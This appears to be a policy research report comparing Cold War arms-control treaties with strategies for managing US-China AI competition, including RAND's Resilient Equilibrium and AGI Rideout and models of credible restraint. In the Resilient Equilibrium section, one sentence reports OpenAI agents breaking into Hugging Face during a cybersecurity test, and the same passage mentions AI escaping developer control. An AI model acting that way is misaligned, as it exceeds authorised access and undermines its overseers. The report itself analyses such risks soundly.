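The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, one of the SALT I agreements, limited missile defences because a good shield against retaliation could make a first strike more attractive. It let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two areas, the capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. Neither country could build a nationwide shield, or test systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and closed the site in 1976.

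Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other intelligence, without on-site inspections, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its defences from them. In 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one in the interior could help guide interceptors. Soviet officials insisted the radar was for tracking satellites, but in 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it.

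This fits both explanations. Missile defences needed large, distinctive radars that took years to build, so each side could monitor the other without on-site inspections. Coe and Vaynman would expect an agreement without inspectors under those conditions, and so would Vaynman and Volpe.

Neither explanation accounts for the end of the treaty, because American satellites could still see Russian radars when President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001. He wanted defences against small missile attacks, especially from countries such as North Korea, and the treaty forbade them. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) makes a related argument that proving compliance without helping the other side's spies is a real problem for new agreements, but other questions about whether rivals will negotiate come first.

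Historians have found several reasons why the superpowers negotiated. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that states may seek disarmament, stability or an advantage over their rival, and that the Nixon administration combined these aims in the ABM Treaty. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the superpowers also wanted to contain challenges to their joint global dominance. Several of these reasons had weakened by 2001, because the Soviet Union no longer existed and the United States was much stronger than Russia.

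The ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences protected the ability to retaliate, not the ability to strike first, so they are a poor precedent for Hendrycks and Khoja's advice against heavily fortifying AI projects.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It allows work on the same microbes for medicine and defence, so whether a laboratory is breaking the rules can depend on its purpose and the amounts it makes. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

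The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. An organisation called Biopreparat ran much of the work under cover of civilian research into drugs and vaccines, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, though American officials suspected a leak. Western governments began to grasp the programme's size only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the work had continued in breach of the convention.

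Vaynman and Volpe count this case as support for their theory, because biotechnology was in the dead zone and the convention failed to restrain a major power. That reading is a little too generous to the theory, which would predict no treaty at all, when in fact states agreed to one.

A better explanation is that the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons and the United States did not. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, so the United States gave up little by signing. Coe and Vaynman leave this case out of their model because a state that does not want a weapon needs no agreement to restrain it. The Soviet Union could hide its weapons in civilian institutes, and it behaved much as the model predicts when the chance of detection is low. It also lost little by signing, since there would be no inspections.

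Later attempts to add inspections faced the trade-off. In 2001, after six years of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft system of declarations and visits. American officials said it would do little to catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The same inspection could have both faults if laboratories are easy to clean up and full of valuable information. Vaynman and Volpe call this a dead zone, and of the three treaties, this one best supports their explanation.

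### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so neither country could count the other's by satellite alone.

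According to Coe and Vaynman, American negotiators at first demanded inspections at any time and in any place, which the Soviet Union refused. The Americans then realised that Soviet inspectors could also visit American factories, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar, and decided they couldn't accept their own proposal. From 1986 both sides worked on narrower inspection terms. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

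The treaty let inspectors check the opening inventories, watch the missiles being destroyed and visit listed bases at short notice. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each side also kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The American inspectors were at Votkinsk in Russia, where the Soviet Union assembled a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one. Their sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

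This case best supports Coe and Vaynman's argument, because the weapons, the rivals and the temptation to cheat stayed much the same while the method of inspection changed. Even the final inspection system would have missed some violations, but it only had to make cheating unattractive. The case also supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument. The missiles were fairly easy to tell from civilian equipment, but armed forces used similar missiles for many purposes, so negotiators had to limit what inspectors could see.

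The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was below 500 kilometres, and that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. President Trump had also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles.

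Inspectors might have settled the argument about range sooner, but American intelligence had found the missile without them. The United States lacked a response that would make Russia give the missile up. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that detects cheating can withdraw the benefits of the agreement. But a government may hesitate to do so because it has put so much work into the agreement and would lose its own benefits too. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The United States withdrew five years after publicly accusing Russia, which is consistent with that argument.

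New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The trade-off between transparency and security contributed to its decline. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts that inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that the three leaders' promise in November to discuss nuclear risks came with no timetable and no mention of new cuts.

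### Applying the record to AI

Vaynman and Volpe's chapter for Kreps and colleagues puts AI in the dead zone. The same software can plan deliveries or coordinate a swarm of attack drones, and an army might be able to adapt a civilian system in hours. Inspectors verifying a limit would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system, which could reveal both military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors can visit civilian nuclear plants without learning much about a country's tanks or ships, because those plants are separate from most of the economy and the armed forces.

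Coe and Vaynman's argument is strongest against limits on how governments use AI models, and weaker against limits on training the largest ones. A big data centre is hard to hide, as a battleship was in 1922. Companies own many of these sites, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that hold few military secrets, though some AI companies now do classified work. But inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary computing for customers without learning how the developer's models work. This resembles the problem at Votkinsk, and whether anyone can build an equivalent sensor for AI chips is partly an engineering question.

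Fast progress in AI would make the task harder. In the earlier example, if a secret programme's monthly chance of success rose from 10% to 15%, the required chance of detection would rise from 39% to about 65%.

The level of a limit also affects how much inspection it needs. Coe and Vaynman note that an agreement to keep a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than an agreement to keep none, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. For the same reason, an AI limit might be easier to check if it left both countries with powerful systems. But if AI systems could rapidly improve their successors, even a small breach might give one country a decisive lead.

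Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments keep military uses of AI recognisable without limiting AI itself. A small group of leading states and companies, which they call an AI cartel, would set the standards. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips and isolated networks, and require that people can follow how they reach decisions. Auditors would check for these features. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to receive advanced military AI, much as customers of nuclear exporters must accept safeguards.

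They think rivals would have selfish reasons to join. Visible forces deter attacks better, and recognisable weapons are easier to limit later if they become too dangerous or expensive. Companies might join to keep governments as customers. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. A cartel would also benefit the leading companies by making it harder for newcomers to compete, an effect Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in some governance schemes. Governments outside the cartel might object for that reason.

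A missing watermark doesn't prove that a model has no military use. A government could put an unmarked civilian model into a weapon, and to rule this out, auditors would have to examine systems that nobody had declared as military, which would again risk exposing secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect early standards to make deception harder, as nuclear safeguards did for Iran. This is plausible for a weapon that needs special chips or a separate network, but much less so for software that runs on ordinary hardware.

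The cartel would do even less about a race to superintelligence. Chinese leaders who feared an American system that could settle the rivalry would not be reassured that a company owned it or that it had no military watermark. The danger would come from the system's capabilities, which its owners or the government could later put to military use.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their proposed cartel would work only if nobody could hold a secret lead for long or gain much from one, and if the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. They think these conditions are likely to hold because Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones and most breakthroughs become public. But these conditions would also leave much less reason for a preventive attack. A cartel could still make ordinary military competition less suspicious and leave more room for later agreements,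 but it would be weakest where states most fear a rival gaining a decisive advantage.

In earlier research, Vaynman and Volpe also suggested that states could address technologies in the dead zone by agreeing on how they behave instead of what they may own. A government can see the effects of a cyberattack without inspecting its rival's software, but it can respond only after the damage is done. That would be too late if the rival had already gained a decisive advantage.

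## Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout: two strategies from RAND

Even if inspectors could never verify limits on AI, the United States and China could make a preventive attack less tempting by reducing what it would achieve. RAND researchers published two such strategies in 2026, neither of which relies on threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Mazarr proposed Resilient Equilibrium in February, and David Frelinger and Karl Mueller followed in April with *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Mazarr and Mueller had both worked on the reply to MAIM by Rehman and colleagues.

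### The four parts of Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and faster in some fields than in others, so no single moment would let one country impose its will on the other. He worries more about a series of separate dangers, such as terrorists using AI to invent a pathogen or an AI system escaping its developer's control. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about most of these. He thought the first such incidents might come within months. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, according to an August investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

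Under Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but later confidence-building measures could build on them. The governments could also work together against dangers that both fear, such as biological terrorism. If either gained powerful new AI capabilities, it would limit its use of them so that the other did not expect to be subjugated.

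Each government would also need to know much more about AI. Mazarr wants American intelligence agencies to follow AI programmes in China and elsewhere, work out which capabilities are advancing fastest, and watch for misuse and loss of control. They would also need to identify who carried out attacks. He thinks this work will become more important than reporting on rival armed forces.

The United States would meanwhile keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind. Mazarr thinks it is unlikely to fall that far behind, but a government that believes it is keeping up has less reason to act desperately. He asks only that the United States stay roughly level, whereas Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would extend its lead over China to gain leverage in negotiations and more time to manage risks.

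The strategy centres on resilience. To keep anyone from crippling its AI industry, the United States would hide, disperse and harden parts of it, defend them against hackers and missiles, and build spare capacity. The rest of society would prepare too, with stronger cybersecurity, better disaster recovery and practice at working when important systems are down. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) also counts adapting and recovering as part of resilience, so repairing damage quickly matters as much as preventing it.

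### How resilience would replace the second strike

Mazarr compares resilience to the secure second strike of the Cold War. He wants anyone planning an attack with superintelligence to expect retaliation, so the victim must keep a wide range of ways to hit back.

The earlier example of the commitment problem gives a rough idea of how much protection this might take. State A, which was about to fall behind, could expect 540 from attacking and at most 210 from keeping the peace. Suppose now that A attacks B's data centres and that the attack may fail to slow B down. If it fails, A ends up with 100, which is the 110 that a stronger B would still concede, minus 10 for the fighting. If it succeeds with probability q, and success is worth 540 as before, A's expected payoff is

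540q + 100(1 − q).

This is more than 210 only if q is above 0.25. B therefore needs to cut the chance of a successful attack to below one in four, but it doesn't need perfect protection.

Assurance makes the task easier. If B could also make credible promises worth another 110 to A, peace would be worth 320, and A would attack only if q were above 0.5. This is a good reason to combine the parts of Mazarr's strategy, because promises and defences that are each too weak alone might together be enough to prevent an attack.

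But the comparison with nuclear weapons is inexact. A missile submarine that survives an attack can destroy the attacker's cities, while a data centre that survives just keeps working. Hardened data centres mostly provide what strategists call deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack through the prospect of failure. Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation. For that, a country would still need armed forces, cyber weapons or sanctions, and it would have to know whom to punish.

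The RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues helped to start included seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which players acted as American policymakers. In the games, China stirred up anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and hacking apart, and to decide who was responsible in time to respond.

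More fundamentally, the second-strike comparison fits nuclear forces and well-defended societies better than it fits data centres. A country that is falling behind fears that the leader will one day use superintelligence against it. Hardening the leader's data centres does nothing to calm this fear, and it takes away one way of acting on it. The weaker country would be reassured by confidence that it could itself survive and retaliate.

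### AGI Rideout

The name AGI Rideout recalls nuclear forces that can ride out an attack, so their commanders do not have to launch at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the whole AI ecosystem resilient, to deter attacks and keep them from interrupting American progress. They also want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled military capabilities, especially those that could lead to aggression and escalation.

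In RAND's September podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller explains that the paper uses "AGI" as shorthand for a broad range of AI much more advanced than today's that could improve itself with little human help. He isn't attached to a particular definition. An anonymous review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), calls this looseness the strategy's central conceptual weakness, since nobody could say when the transition to AGI had begun. But vagueness matters less for Rideout than for MAIM. A company can reinforce a substation without knowing how close anyone is to AGI, whereas a state that threatens to attack at a certain point has to know when a rival has reached it.

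According to the review, the measures include hardening, dispersing and duplicating infrastructure, building AI-enabled defences, adapting the industrial base and protecting key people. Protecting people makes sense because an attacker could slow a project by killing or kidnapping its researchers, and an experienced team can't be duplicated as infrastructure can.

The review also describes two new bodies, a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch adversaries' AI development for destabilising military uses and a Strategic AI Response Agency to help produce countermeasures quickly. Speed would matter in submarine detection, for example. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster, twenty years of expected progress could arrive in two, while navies would still be using submarines they had designed decades earlier. With enough warning, a navy could add decoys, change its patrols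 or shift some of its nuclear weapons to other launchers.

The review argues that Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves, because they doubt that states can tell when a rival is approaching AGI, yet expect the intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. The difference between the two tasks partly answers this objection. New sensors have to be tested at sea and drone swarms have to be built in factories, and spies have long experience of detecting both. Cyber weapons are harder to detect, since a rival could develop and test them within its own networks. The review also questions whether new agencies would speed anything up, because they often add delays and fight over responsibilities.

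Frelinger and Mueller's strategies aim neither to win the race nor to slow it. According to the review, they argue that a policy of racing to win depends on the assumptions that the United States will reach AGI first, that its advantage will appear quickly, that the advantage will last, that no rival will launch a preventive attack, and that society will cope with the disruption. If these five assumptions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, all five would hold only about a third of the time. They aren't independent, however. For instance, an advantage that appears quickly may be more likely to last, but it is also more likely to provoke an attack.

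In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), RAND vice president Jim Mitre warns that an American crash programme might push China to race, while a moratorium might let China or another country get ahead. Rideout avoids having to choose between the two, because the United States could begin most of it alone and would benefit from much of it whether AI progress turned out to be fast or slow.

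### Protecting data centres, chips and power

Both strategies need AI infrastructure that can survive an attack. As an illustration, the table gives the chance that an attack stops a project if the attacker strikes every site the project uses and each strike succeeds or fails independently.

| Arrangement | Unhardened sites (each strike has an 80% chance of success) | Hardened sites (each strike has a 40% chance of success) |
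|---|---|---|
| One site | 80% | 40% |
| Three sites, all of them needed | 99% | 78% |
| Three sites, any one of them enough | 51% | 6% |

Dispersal without spare capacity makes the project easier to stop, because losing any one of the three sites stops it. This matters if developers learn to spread a single training run across several data centres but can't continue it when one goes down. Only hardening, dispersal and spare capacity together bring the attacker's chances below the one in four that would have deterred state A.

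Spare capacity is also the expensive part. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that by 2030 the United States needs to invest an extra $500 billion or more in computing, but only $2 billion in cyber and physical defences. Demand for AI computing already exceeds supply, so little would be spare in an emergency. The review of Rideout doubts the paper's claim that the strategy would be relatively cheap, and these figures support that doubt. But companies could use much of the extra computing in peacetime, so most of the money would not be spent on security alone. A government could also create a reserve more cheaply by deciding in advance which ordinary services to shut down in a crisis.

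The table is too optimistic if one failure can spread to several sites. Data centres on the same power grid might lose power together, and the American Security Project warns that attacks or instability could also disrupt infrastructure connected to them. It wants faster permits for new power supplies, minimum federal security standards and a single authority to coordinate power, water and data infrastructure.

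Sites that share components can share weaknesses. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that data centres depend on some parts from China, which could tamper with them or cut off the supply. IAPS wants governments to map these dependencies and move production to more trusted places. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also warns of hidden sabotage, and says that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

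Companies in Taiwan make and package most AI chips. A war over the island could therefore leave the United States unable to replace the chips it lost in an attack, even if it had widely dispersed its data centres. A stockpile would help for a while, but AI chips go out of date quickly.

Protection against theft is a separate problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for sites that run finished models for national security and emergency services. Each site would have strictly separated sections and data diodes, which let information through in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that critical parts behave as intended. RAND thinks companies could build such a site today. The site would make a model much harder to steal or secretly alter, but it would still need air defences and a reliable power supply.

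### Comparing the strategies

| | Resilient Equilibrium | AGI Rideout |
|---|---|---|
| Expected path to advanced AI | Gradual and uneven | Any path |
| Attacks on a rival's AI programme | Both countries promise not to make them | Rejects large preventive attacks |
| Own AI development | Enough investment to stay roughly level | Keep progress going without trying to win or slow the race |
| Intelligence | Rival programmes, misuse and loss of control | Mainly military uses of AI that could upset the balance |
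| What to protect | AI infrastructure and society as a whole | Mainly the AI ecosystem |
| New enemy weapons | Keep many ways to retaliate | Develop specific countermeasures |

Mazarr's strategy would do more to reassure a nervous rival, since AGI Rideout offers little reassurance to a Chinese government that doesn't believe American promises. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is more useful if the rival stays hostile, because Mazarr says little about what the United States should do if China developed a weapon that threatened the American ability to retaliate. The strategies don't conflict on most practical steps, so a government could adopt Mazarr's promises along with Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures.

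### Will superintelligence arrive gradually?

Mazarr's argument depends more on the pace of progress. He thinks biology, scientific discovery and strategy are too complicated for even a very intelligent system to master suddenly. Scientists would need time to validate discoveries, and factories would need time to turn them into products. He also expects developers will have to go beyond transformers, the design behind today's language models. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) takes a similar view, comparing AI competition to a marathon in which countries gain by using the technology widely.

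Mitre, also at RAND, is less confident and has warned that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025).

METR's tests are one way to check the pace. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. It initially gave Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a score of 14.5 hours. The newsletter *AI 157 burn the boats* called the result highly noisy but estimated that scores were now doubling at least every three to four months. It noted that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had recently predicted that models would not reach 24 hours until the end of 2026.

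The noise makes it hard to see any change in the speed of progress. METR later put the same model at about 12 hours. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex only 6.5 hours, perhaps because its testing software suited that model badly. In May 2026 METR said it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks. Progress in the best models may therefore have sped up or slowed down since then without these tests showing it.

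Steady growth can still be too fast for Mazarr's premise that progress will be gradual. Fist and colleagues say that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months. At that rate, a country six months ahead has 2.3 times its rival's capability. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would give it 64 times its rival's capability. Mazarr's premise therefore depends on doubling times staying long compared with the time a rival needs to catch up.

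They might not stay long if AI systems took over AI research. Fist and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards full automation but are less sure how much it would speed up AI progress. In a simple model, AI systems do all the research, and every doubling of their ability doubles the amount of research they do, but each new doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that less than 7. In principle, an endless series of doublings would fit into four years, so progress would become extremely fast until something else limited it.

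But if each doubling takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, the next ones take 15 months and then almost 19. Progress slows even though AI does all the work. A shortage of chips for experiments could slow it further. Evidence that AI is automating research therefore doesn't settle whether progress will be abrupt. Knowing how quickly new improvements are getting harder to find would help more.

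Benchmarks are also a poor guide to power. In a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants wanted governments to look instead for systems that can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. Their estimates of when AGI might arrive varied widely, though several noted that experts had come to expect it sooner.

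Mazarr also finds it reassuring that progress will be uneven, but AI that was far ahead in cyberattack alone might upset the military balance for a time. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, describes the first mover's advantage in cyber as "significant but perishable". That supports Mazarr's view that permanent dominance is unlikely, but a government whose advantage won't last has a reason to use it soon.

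He expects leaders to see that progress is gradual and to stay calm. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in 2025 in which RAND tested something close to this expectation. Participants, some of them former senior security officials, played the president's national security advisers. They learned that a Chinese AI system called LING MAO was repairing software so quickly that American spies were losing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone companies, and the evidence pointed to Beijing but was not conclusive.

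Many participants wanted to sabotage the system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and several spoke of "use it or lose it". They knew little about what LING MAO could do, or even how far comparable American models had progressed. In another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that belief in a first-mover advantage drove support for destabilising responses.

Real leaders might be more cautious, because players in a game don't face the consequences of a war and RAND designed these scenarios as emergencies. Still, LING MAO was far short of superintelligence. If a partial advance in one field can produce that reaction, gradual progress may bring a series of such crises.

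### What would remain if progress were abrupt

Mazarr accepts that leaders might behave differently if they faced a single threshold and the prospect of strategic defeat. Resilient Equilibrium would then be much weaker. Investing enough to stay roughly level wouldn't work if a lead of a few weeks could become overwhelming. The leading state could soon break its promises without fear of punishment, and its hardened data centres would help it finish first. Preparations against accidents, terrorists and cyberattacks would still be useful, although they might not be enough.

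Frelinger and Mueller intend Rideout to work however AI develops. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues, however, that if AI rapidly improved itself, riding out the transition might only postpone a country's strategic irrelevance, and that countermeasures could come too late.

Suppose one country needs 12 months to design a weapon and 12 more to build it. Its rival finds out after 3 months, spends 6 months designing a countermeasure and 12 building it, and is ready in month 21, 3 months before the weapon. If superintelligence cuts the weapon's design to 1 month, the weapon is ready in month 13, and the rival is exposed for 8 months. A software weapon would need no factory, so the rival might have almost no time to respond.

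Countermeasures a country had already built would be much more useful in that situation than an agency for designing new ones. The most important is a nuclear force that can survive an attack, which doesn't depend on keeping up in AI. Fearon argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a large, well-hidden arsenal. If so, a country could fall far behind in AI and still be too dangerous to attack. It might lose a great deal of wealth and influence, but it would have less reason to start a war to prevent that.

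### When protection looks like preparation for dominance

The crisis in the LING MAO game began when China made a defensive repair to its own software and the American players treated their loss of access as a threat. In Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller hope that resilience and a defensive posture will calm China, but the anonymous reviewer says Beijing might likewise see preparations for a breakout or a technological monopoly. The reviewer thinks they assume too readily that Chinese leaders share their idea of stability.

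Spare computing capacity is the hardest measure to make reassuring. A reserve large enough to replace several damaged data centres is also large enough for a bigger training run, and China could not easily tell which use the United States had in mind. Concealment would raise similar suspicions and make inspections harder. Even protection against theft could worry a rival, because a country that has fallen behind might catch up by stealing a model. Backup power and protection against tampering are less alarming, although they would also help a country that meant to race.

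Before the ABM Treaty, the superpowers distrusted each other's missile defences for much the same reason. The United States could reduce China's suspicion by openly protecting ordinary commercial data centres before anyone seemed close to superintelligence. If it waited until a decisive project was under way, China might think it had only months left to attack. The United States could also keep reserve chips in ordinary commercial use, where suddenly moving them to a single project might be easier to notice.

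For this to be mutual, the United States would also have to accept that China would protect its own AI programme. American agencies would be less able to spy on and sabotage Chinese projects, which is what alarmed the players in the LING MAO game. Mazarr's strategy would also be harder to carry out, because he wants each country to be confident that it knows what the other is doing, and good cybersecurity in both would leave each knowing less.

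## Promises of restraint by the leading state

A rival will still want to know what the leading country would do with a superintelligence, however well that country protects its data centres. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

In this proposal, "restraint" has a narrower meaning than Mazarr gives it. The United States could still build the most powerful systems and might even gain a decisive strategic advantage. It would promise only not to "trample" its adversaries, that is, not to use that advantage to threaten their existence as independent states.

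These proposals mostly concern the US government, although private companies develop the leading American models. The government already buys AI from these companies for military use, and rivals may see little difference between the government and the companies. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's work, including its Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

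Some Americans would object to reassuring an adversary at all. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would do so for its own benefit, since a war with a country of similar strength would do it enormous harm even if it won. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

### Why partial reassurance can be enough

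A rival can hold back without being certain of its own safety. It may doubt that AI could give anyone dominance, that the United States would be the country to get it, or that the United States would abuse it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival puts the chances of these three at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, each assuming that the earlier ones have come true. Its chance of being trampled is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. If being trampled would mean a loss of 1,000, its expected loss from waiting is 120. If a preventive war would mean a loss of 100 and is certain to stop the American project, the rival attacks. If American promises lower the last figure from 0.4 to 0.3, the expected loss from waiting falls to 90 and the rival holds back.

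The assumption that the attack would succeed matters. If the attack had only an 80% chance of success, it would avert 96 of the expected loss of 120, less than the 100 the rival would lose by going to war. The rival would then hold back without any new promises.

The rival's estimates will also change over time, so a promise that is good enough today could fail just as the technology becomes most dangerous. One reason for a low first figure, according to IAPS, is that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. But if new breakthroughs raised the first two figures to 0.8 and 0.9, the United States would have to bring the chance of abuse down to about 0.14, or to 0.1 for a rival that was sure of American dominance.

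The leading state's promise of restraint might not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs to trust it only until then.

### Two obstacles

Patell and Guest think that powerful AI makes two familiar problems with promises much worse. One, which they call the power shift problem, is a form of the commitment problem. A $100 billion penalty for breaking a promise would hurt the United States today, but it might seem trivial if AI had made the country many times richer. Other governments' disapproval would also matter less to a country that no longer needed their cooperation.

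The type shift problem is that the leading state's intentions can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same officials may become more ambitious when dominance is within reach. Nobody in government has ever held that much power, so officials' past moderation is limited evidence of how they would use it.

In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that expects the United States to gain a decisive advantage holds back only if

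p ≤ c/V,

where p is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c is the cost of a preventive war to the rival, and V is what it would lose by being trampled. With the costs in the example above, the limit is 100/1,000, or 10%. Even a 3% chance of such a change each year would exceed that limit by the end of one four-year presidential term.

### Four costly signals

Any state can promise to behave well, so political scientists look for costly signals, which a state sends by giving something up or putting something at risk to back its promise. Patell and Guest adapt models by Fearon and Powell to compare four kinds of costly signals.

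In the model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses a signal of size m. Its rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack would reduce each side's payoff by c. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it is worth D to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one.

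A signal can help by showing the rival which of the two types it faces. It can also bind both types, so that even an aggressive state keeps its promise.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Binds an aggressive state | Separates the two types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | If m is at least D | Only if m is at least D + c and r is at least c |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Never | Never |
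| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Never | Never |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the payment if it keeps its promise | If m is at least D | Only if m is at least D + c and r is at least c |

Here r is the harm an aggressive state expects if it leaves its advantage unused, for instance because its rival might catch up and threaten it.

Governments usually commit themselves through public pledges, because breaking a pledge would damage their reputation. If dominance is worth 500 to an aggressive state and each side would lose 100 in a war, a penalty of 500 or more for breaking the pledge would make the state keep it. But the pledge would not reveal that the state was aggressive, because making it carries no penalty in itself and avoids a war.

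A promise would separate the types only if an aggressive state preferred an early war to making it. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 600, and the aggressive state would have to see keeping it as at least as bad as the war. The rival would then identify the aggressive state and attack it, so separating the types would lead to war. A promise that binds both types keeps the peace, though it fits less well with the idea of learning a rival's true intentions.

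Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive state has more to gain from looking peaceful. A restrained state would pay up to 100 to avoid the war, while an aggressive state would pay up to 600 because it would also get the chance to dominate. An aggressive state could therefore match any payment a restrained state would make, and paying would not reduce its reason to use its advantage. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, have the same flaw because the state pays them whether or not it keeps its promise.

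A reducible cost works like a deposit. The United States might hand valuable assets to a third party and get them back only if it kept its promise. The conditions are the same as for tying hands, but the penalty would be the loss of the assets, so it wouldn't depend on voters or foreign governments being angry enough to punish a broken promise.

Neither kind of penalty fully solves the type shift problem, because a penalty of 500 would keep a government that values dominance at 500 to its promise, but not a successor that values it at 800.

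### Would anyone punish a broken promise?

Public promises not to attack have sometimes helped to settle crises. In 1962, President Kennedy helped to end the Cuban missile crisis by pledging that the United States would not invade Cuba. It is harder to establish whether breaking such a promise would do a country much harm.

Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested part of the question on 1,515 American adults. They read about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Some were also told that the build-up could violate that country's earlier commitment to peace. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

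Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points and Japan's by 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91. The share of people who said they were likely to believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan it fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

The effect was less consistent when Takei asked instead about support for the country's new policy, willingness to work with its government, and trust in its government and its citizens. Only three of the eight results showed a significant loss, and on these measures China did not suffer more than Japan. People could evidently distrust a country's promises and still want to cooperate with it.

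If people elsewhere react in the same way, the pattern is a problem for American assurances. The United States would lose the most credibility with rivals such as China, which could do little in response once overpowered, and less with allies, whose cooperation might still matter. Takei thinks the risk of reputational damage can support assurances, but he leaves open whether it makes a promise more believable.

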